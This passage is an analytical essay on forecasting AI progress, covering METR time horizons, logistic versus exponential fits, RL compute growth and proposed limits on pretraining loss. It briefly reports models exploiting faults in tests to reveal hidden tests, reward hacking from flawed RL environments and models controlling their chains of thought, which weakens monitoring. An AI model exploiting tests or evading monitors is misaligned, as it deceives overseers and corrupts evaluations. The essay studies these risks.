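Of the 15 models, eight have no reasoning training, and only one of those, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out after o1-preview. It was released a month before the estimated inflection of the base curve. All later models in the record are reasoning models, whose results show only the product of the two abilities. For example, o3's 91 minutes could be a base of 30 minutes multiplied by three or a base of 45 multiplied by two. How the result is split depends mostly on the shape of the logistic formula and only slightly on the data.

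The estimated inflection date of late 2024 also fits the argument badly. Ge and colleagues write that base models had plateaued and that reasoning had kept growing since 2023. But a logistic curve grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection and still has half its height to gain, so their fit implies that base models were improving quickly in late 2024. OpenAI's loss series supports their text better than their fit does until 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly and the assumption of a lasting base plateau failed.

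Pairs of models that share a base, or nearly do, give a more direct estimate of the reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r. DeepSeek-V3 has a horizon of 18 minutes, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, has one of 27 minutes, about 1.5 times as long. o1's horizon is 4.3 times GPT-4o's, at the same pretraining loss. o1 and R1 came out within two months of each other, yet the formula allows only one value of r for each date. These horizons are very uncertain (9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1), but the two companies had probably gained very different amounts from reasoning by then. A curve of only the best model in each period hides that difference.

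### Whether a product of logistic curves can speed up

The preprint also contains a theorem. It concerns the product of k logistic curves that reach their inflection points one after another:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and the spacing between the curves, α, is at least 2. Ge and colleagues prove that f grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point, grows at a declining exponential rate until the final inflection point, and then levels off. They interpret this as a description of technological progress, in which each new technology takes over as the previous one fades, and overall progress can look exponential for a long time.

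But this product can never speed up on a logarithmic chart. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

d ln f / dx = Σ (1 − σ(x − iα))

Every term in the sum falls over time. The total starts near k and drops by about one as each curve passes its inflection, so doubling times can only get longer. But they got shorter in METR's record, where the original measurements give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 109 days for models released since 2024 (METR, 2026).

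The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because it contains 1 + γ₂r instead of r alone. While r is tiny, the 1 dominates and reasoning hardly matters. As r grows, its contribution takes over. With γ₂ set at 100 for illustration, the factor develops like this over roughly equal steps of time:

| r | 1 + 100r | Growth in 1 + 100r | Growth in r alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | | |
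| 0.01 | 2 | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 51 | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 91 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The third column rises and then falls, as a late second curve should, while the fourth never rises. The theorem therefore does not support the feature of the record that most suggests a second curve. Both formulas eventually level off whatever the data, because they contain logistic curves.

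### The forecasts against later models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The single logistic reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025, at a little over 100 minutes, between o3 and Grok 4, so its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

One model had already passed that ceiling when the preprint appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in the table, and METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for it in December. It is not among the 15, and adding it changes the answer a great deal. Logistic curves with ceilings from about 7 to 17 hours and inflection points from October 2025 to June 2026 then have squared errors within a tenth of one another, and an ordinary exponential fits about as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* objects to logistic fits in general for this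 reason, since with data only from the left side of the curve, small changes produce wildly different ceilings. Still, Opus 4.5 alone didn't refute the lower ceiling, because its 95 per cent interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. METR added it to its tracker eleven days after the date on the preprint, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised some recent models' horizons, but this would account for only part of the gap. The largest increase METR reported was 55 per cent, for GPT-5, and removing an increase of that size from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would still leave nearly eight.

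The two-curve formula and METR's exponential had both failed as forecasts by February 2026, though Ge and colleagues report that the two stay close until about 3 July 2026. The exponential fitted to the 15 models gives just under 3 hours for early February and a little under 5 for early July, but Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours in February. Neither a plateau nor a constant seven-month doubling predicted a result that high.

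A shorter doubling time predicts better. METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 is 89 days. Doubling GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes at that rate gives nearly 15 hours by the release of Opus 4.6. This supports recent exponential growth, but a forecaster had to decide that the years before 2024 were no longer relevant.

### The measurement limit

A modest change in METR's tasks was enough to steepen the trend. Its January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 per cent, GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

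The revised set contains only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Any plateau near that level could reflect a shortage of long tasks.

Cheating then also made the horizon harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five difficult tasks instead of one long series (METR, 2026).

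Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. The update counts against a plateau in 2026 on work that a program can check. It can't confirm or refute an inflection in June, because a logistic curve is still rising quickly a few months after its inflection.

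In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam argues that charts of test tasks mislead in the other direction. He compares them with OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that agents completed at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A second curve estimated from checkable programming tasks may not describe messier work.

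Even on a fixed set of tasks, multiplying human completion time by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They used the results to estimate how difficulty changes with human time, whereas METR had assumed that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose elsewhere at close to the rate METR had assumed. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

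The best models without reasoning training crossed most of that flat stretch, from GPT-4's 5 minutes to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30. Measured by difficulty, they gained less than METR's chart suggests, and the later reasoning models gained more. Correcting for this would probably sharpen the late-2024 bend, which helps the case for a second curve, but it also shows that the choice of scale can create or remove a bend.

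### When the slope changed

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and tried 5,000 dates for the join. The best fit put the join at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85 to 90 per cent. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

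Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI applied two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise extra constants. Both favoured the bend, AIC with an evidence ratio of 13.5 and BIC with a Bayes factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, AIC favoured the bend in 90 per cent of the samples and BIC in about 80 per cent. A bend is therefore likely but not certain.

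The estimated date of the bend is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after that date and after the end of the estimate's interval on 19 August. Yet the largest increases in the index after GPT-4 came with reasoning models. o1-preview and o1-mini raised the record by 4.1 points in September, and o1 raised it by 5.9 in December. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training, raised it by 4.0 in May.

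Part of the conflict may arise because the fitted lines have to meet. Suppose a score stays flat for two years, jumps by 10 points in one day and then rises by 5 points a year. We measure it every six months from the start until a year and a half after the jump, including on the day of the jump. The best pair of joined lines bends ten and a half months before the jump and rises by 8 points a year afterwards. Joined lines can't represent a jump, so the fit starts the rise too early and makes it too steep. Gemini 1.5 Pro's jump in May would also make the bend earlier.

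Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring them to meet. On the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, reasoning models showed a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. A fourth measure, based on programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

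This combination doesn't fit a one-time step alone, which would leave the later slope unchanged. But something other than reasoning might have steepened the slope. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. The jump and the steeper slope could also have different causes. For example, learning to use long chains of thought may have produced the jump, while rapid growth in RL compute steepened the slope.

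### What a bend can show about its cause

The date of a bend in the curve can rule out causes that came after it, if the date is precise enough. It can't separate causes that arrived together. It also can't show whether progress per unit of compute changed, since scores rise faster over time when developers increase RL compute faster.

Anthropic's models show how much extra information is needed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's data on training and compute, and to results from unreleased models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused this.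 It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called that figure very uncertain.

Outsiders couldn't have used release dates to rule out compute as the explanation, or even to determine the shape of the change. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single step at Mythos followed by the old pace, while the unreleased models show continuing acceleration. Readers also can't check most of the case for METR's explanation, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

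The acceleration may also be specific to one company. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. That difference is much smaller than Anthropic's. A chart of the best model at each date can bend just because a different company takes the lead.

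### Comparing one curve with two

Despite these limits, a fair comparison can show which curves are still consistent with the record. It requires fitting and scoring every curve on the logarithm of the time horizon, or on an index such as the ECI that is already roughly linear in time. It also requires fitting the curves without the latest models and comparing their predictions with those models' results.

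We can try this on METR's original measurements by using the 12 models in the table up to o3, from April 2025, to predict the next three and Claude Opus 4.5. We compare three fits to the logarithms of the measurements: a straight line through all 12 models, a line through only those released since 2023, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. For the third fit, we use only the reasoning line to make predictions, since all four later models are reasoning models. Typical errors are given as factors, so 1.5 means a prediction that is 1.5 times the true value or two-thirds of it.

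| Curve | Typical error, all four models | Without Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One line, models since 2019 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| One line, models since 2023 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Separate line for reasoning models | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The separate reasoning line does slightly better with all four models, but the single line since 2023 does better if one of them is removed. A fair comparison at the end of 2025 would therefore have ended in a tie.

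Opus 4.6 has a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Extended to February 2026, the reasoning line gives 9 hours, while the single line since 2023 gives 2.9. The change of tasks is too small to explain the single line's fourfold miss. The reasoning line came closer, but it rests on just four models released over seven months, so its success is not strong evidence for its exact slope.

A single straight line is also a weak comparison, because a single curve that gradually steepens could do just as well as two lines. Epoch AI tested this in its April analysis with eight types of curve. It fitted each one to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, added the next observation and repeated the process. It then checked whether removing any one observation or a block of them changed which type predicted best. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted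 best across the three accelerating measures, but on each measure several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

The labels also give the separate lines an advantage that no forecaster had in 2023, when nobody knew that a new kind of model would arrive. Six of Epoch AI's eight curves allow only a constant or rising pace. The comparison is good evidence of acceleration up to early 2026, but it doesn't test the slowdown that Ge and colleagues expect. A test of that slowdown should include at least one candidate curve with a ceiling and a held-out period that extends well past the predicted inflection.

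*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but describes the history of air-speed records as three or four successive generations of progress. Ge and colleagues also accept that another breakthrough could start a new curve. Fitting curves to past dates cannot show whether one will, but it can identify the range of curves whose errors on held-out models are too similar to tell apart, along with each curve's ceiling and inflection date. For the horizons available when the preprint appeared, that range included ceilings of 7 and 17 hours, as well as no ceiling.

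## Turning each pattern into a forecast

Release dates alone can't show whether progress has a ceiling, so a forecaster has to start by choosing the resource that drives the curve. The forecaster then projects that resource's growth, puts the result into the fitted formula and says what would end the trend.

Pretraining is the easiest to forecast, because its main input is training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). Compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and investment grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. These factors multiply to about 11, which *From AGI to ASI* rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

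Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about fifty times the compute. Growth in compute alone would halve the gap in 2.8 years, or in 1.7 years if algorithms also improved. If investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still halve it in 2.6 years.

### When reinforcement learning catches up

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to RL compute. If it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

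The date depends on how small RL was at the start. If RL takes a share s of all training compute and grows by a factor a each year, while the total grows by a factor t, it catches up after

ln(1/s) / ln(a/t) years

Suppose that RL takes 1 per cent and grows tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. RL then gains on the total by a factor of 200 a year and closes the hundredfold gap in about ten months. Other starting shares give these times:

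| RL's starting share of training compute | Months until RL matches the total |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 4% | 7 |
| 17% | 4 |

Epoch AI had little evidence about the true share. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 20 per cent as much compute as pretraining, several times the share that DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero. The figure was under 1 per cent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had first learned from chains of thought written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed less RL of their own. But a hundredfold error in the starting share moves the date by only ten months.

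If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points to a score, RL adds 3b points a year while it is catching up. Once it has caught up and its compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.7b points a year, so gains slow by a factor of about 4.3. With Epoch AI's figure of fourfold growth, the factor is 5.0. Epoch AI said only that progress might slow once RL catches up, and that models might keep improving quickly if better data or algorithms caused most of the gains so far, which it considered possible.

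The companies have not published RL's share since then, so outsiders can't check the date directly. RL has clearly grown in importance. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tasks, involved RL by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. But one supplier's workload is a poor measure of how developers divide their compute.

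Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which roughly limits how fast its RL compute can have grown. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At tenfold growth every four months, RL compute would rise from that level to 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine months. If Anthropic started near R1's level and its figure includes RL, its RL compute can't have kept growing at that pace through 2026.

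But the expected slowdown in scores did not happen. The gain from o1 to o3 implies that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds at most 6.5 points to the AECI. At that rate, RL would have added 19.5 points a year before catching up and 4.5 afterwards. OpenAI's score actually rose by about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI score has risen steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is probably partly because OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly in 2026, just when growth in RL compute should have been slowing. A forecast based on RL compute alone left out that improvement and any improvement in RL methods.

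### Three years under each hypothesis

We compare the four hypotheses from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. We assume that RL has caught up and that total training compute grows fivefold a year, so RL compute grows by 2.1 tenfold steps in three years. We also assume that each tenfold step adds 6.5 points. The base models either stop improving or continue at their earlier pace, which was 14 points a year for the best models overall and 6 for models without reasoning training, based on Epoch AI's figures.

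| Hypothesis | Gain if base models stop improving | Gain if they continue at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single law | 0 points | 42 points |
| One-time step | 0 points | 18 points |
| Separate curve | 14 points | 32 points |
| Dependent curve | Less than 14 points | 38 points, if RL's effect per step doubles |

Under the single law, pretraining accounts for all 14 points a year, so a slowdown in RL compute would not change its forecast. The comparisons at equal loss have already refuted the law's strict form, but it is useful as a reference. Its leading indicator is the loss of base models before RL. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but not that it determines the final score.

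If RL produced a one-time step, it has already delivered its gain and only the 6 points a year remain. Epoch AI attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute, which is how a step would look at first. Later gains can be measured by comparing successive reasoning models that have the same base and use the same number of tokens. If several rounds of better-funded RL add almost nothing, the step has ended.

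A separate curve still gives 14 points when the base model is frozen. RL's share of training compute is the useful indicator for this pattern, because a rising share means RL compute can still grow faster than the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among its three public measures. An annual figure that separated pretraining from RL would show when RL had finished catching up.

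The doubling in the dependent curve is an invented value, because the joint law from chess gives no slope for language models. It means RL adds 6.5 points per tenfold step at the start and 13 at the end. With a frozen base, the gain falls below 14 points because scores approach that base's ceiling. A developer could detect this curve early by applying the same RL method to each new base and recording how many points it adds.

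This forecast is approximate. Using Epoch AI's public index, where o3 leads o1 by only 4.4 points, would reduce RL's contribution over three years from 14 points to 9. The estimate of 6 points a year may understate what better base models can add, because developers have concentrated on reasoning models since 2024. The calculation also leaves out better RL methods and longer answers, either of which could raise the figures in the last two rows. Even so, the choice of hypothesis matters a great deal, because the difference between 18 and 42 points is slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

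### Running out of things to practise on

RL also needs varied tasks, which more chips don't supply. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough of them. Developers may also have to run many parallel experiments to learn which tasks and rewards work, and these experiments could cost far more than the training run itself.

To improve quickly at a task, models need an environment that developers can copy as well as a result that a program can check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh asks why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. He answers that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers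 therefore build copies of common websites and applications. This takes a lot of labour now, but it could become much cheaper once models write the copies themselves.

Running a business or winning an election is harder to turn into practice tasks for a model. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun events to see which decision caused it. Current training needs many attempts at each task, so this kind of work gives RL very little to train on. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about data in general, and think that models could learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

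The shortage would hardly matter if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. Dwarkesh says the companies are betting that it will, and calls the outcome an open empirical question. He takes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a hint that training on short texts may not carry over fully to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but it has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells training environments, so it benefits if customers believe each kind of work needs its own.

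The experiments described earlier offer some support for Rane. In Tan and colleagues' study, RL on mathematics barely changed Qwen's programming scores, although in Cheng and colleagues' study it helped on a puzzle task. For work inside companies, Naam draws on data from OpenAI and Google and argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to grade them.

A forecast for the wider economy therefore also needs the share of a gain on checkable tasks that carries over to other work. If that share were 30 per cent, the 14-point gain from RL under the separate curve would mean a gain of only about 4 points on tasks that are hard to check. No one has measured this share for a leading model, and it probably differs between types of work such as legal research and managing people.

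### The forecasts for 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, apparently because he estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds little. The 2026 losses undermine his earlier assumption that pretraining had stalled, but they don't affect that estimate.

Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks the same year could conceivably bring an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements", because OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began suddenly. Pretraining research has also missed simple ideas for years at a time, so he thinks capable models might find many of them quickly. He concedes that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Testing an idea can take a lot of compute, which could hold back these advancements.

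Whether the fall in loss will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a backlog of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in OpenAI's loss curve. OpenAI itself mostly credits long-term research and compute, which is consistent with gw's account. If gw is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

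The two views imply different dates for reaching a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. OpenAI's unreleased model stood at 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 in spring 2029. Unless OpenAI delays training for safety reasons, the next few published losses should show fairly quickly whether the 2026 pace reflects a backlog or a lasting acceleration.

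The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicted very rapid progress in the original scenario and still does in its recent updates. Naam objects that such forecasts rely on the task lengths in METR's chart and assume that performance on those tasks carries over to real research. But METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the earlier pace, which supports the forecasts of rapid progress. thezvi calls this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. The result also surprised some well-informed forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

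Naam and METR could both be right, because Anthropic's index may rise quickly while performance on messy research tasks at OpenAI improves slowly. The forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same company and kind of work.

Ge and colleagues think that sustained growth would need another breakthrough, since their formula contains two curves with ceilings and no third.

### Does a new curve always arrive?

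Optimists often answer that AI has found a new source of progress whenever an old one faded. For language models, this has clearly happened once, when reasoning models arrived while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. There are four cases if we include the earlier moves to neural networks trained on graphics chips, transformers, and large-scale pretraining.

Four successes in four attempts are weak evidence for a rule. If a new curve arrives in time with probability q on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance of four successes is q⁴. That exceeds 5 per cent for any q above 0.47, so the record is compatible with a q of about one half. If only the one clear case is counted, the chance of success is q itself, and even a q of 0.05 meets the 5 per cent threshold.

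The cases are also selected, since people would not be counting AI's successive curves if it had stalled in 2015. A series of curves can also end. Aircraft speed is a favourite example of one technology taking over from another, yet the official speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. The number of curves also depends on the historian. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and a historian could draw those as one long curve or dozens of short ones.

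A better argument for expecting another curve is that companies are looking for one. Epoch AI mentions reports that OpenAI had been working on reasoning models since 2023, well before the news of disappointing pretraining runs in late 2024. The next method may also already exist in some lab. Dwarkesh's candidate is learning from use, where a model would update its parameters based on the work it does for customers. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's compute goes to running models and currently does almost nothing to improve them.

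For a three-year forecast, however, the new curve matters only if it arrives within those three years. If such methods appeared at random, once every five years on average, there would be a 55 per cent chance (e^(−3/5)) of seeing none in that time. A forecaster can therefore be confident that another will come and still expect a slowdown first.

### A limit on pretraining loss

These forecasts now matter for policy because Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures. A developer would not train a model past a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date. According to 机器之心, loss is attractive partly because a developer can measure it before RL begins, and so before a model enters a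 stage that may be dangerous.

A binding limit on loss would hold base models roughly where they are (the first column of the three-year outlook), but its effect on finished models would depend on which hypothesis is true. They would stop improving under the single law or the one-time step, improve by 14 points under a separate curve, and improve by somewhat less under a dependent curve. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 favours the other three hypotheses over the single law, so a developer could not assume that a limit on loss would also limit what its finished models can do.

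Kaplan makes the same objection using OpenAI's models. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

He also expects developers to game the measure. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could add a second objective to pretraining or switch to a method that doesn't directly minimise next-token loss. The reported loss would look worse, but the model would be just as good after RL. Customers don't choose models by pretraining loss, so a worse number does a company almost no harm. Lowering a score such as the ECI is harder, because the company would have to weaken its product or lie about the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

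Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more RL on smaller base models. They might even move next-token prediction into the RL stage to avoid the limit. He considers this more dangerous, because a model optimised intensely against a badly designed reward can learn to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and flaws in some of them contributed to recent alignment failures.

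Kaplan supports this with misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the base model gets larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test. The comparison is also between different base models, while his claim is about using more RL to compensate for a weaker base. Testing that claim would require applying several amounts of RL to the same base.

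He accepts that Pachocki is worried about a real danger. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read the chain of thought miss more. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan thinks stronger monitoring models can offset much of this.

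Checking whether companies face a shared limit also requires a common test set. Microsoft could publish a loss comparable with OpenAI's only because it had access to OpenAI's test set. Suleyman described that access as a special case and said companies would need other test sets in future. According to PYMNTS's summary, Google DeepMind researchers raised a different doubt, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

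Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research. This package would cover gains from both pretraining and RL, but it is harder to negotiate than a single number. His own proposal also relies on an index that is harder to interpret near the top of its range.

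In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) avoid choosing between the stages by proposing a limit on all compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than let a company relabel capabilities work as something else. A developer under such a limit gains nothing by moving compute from pretraining to RL, but it could still gain from better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute.

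### Laws that count training compute

Better algorithms have already weakened the laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, including some that, according to its chief architect Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL, which a single-run threshold may not count.

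Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. That would cover more of today's models, but algorithmic progress would erode that coverage too. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls threefold to sixfold a year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in 1.3 to 2.1 years, so the lower threshold would restore the original coverage for only about that long. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, or add measured capabilities to the criteria for which models the law covers. The second option would catch a model that improved through RL or a better algorithm, provided someone tested it before the company put it to use.
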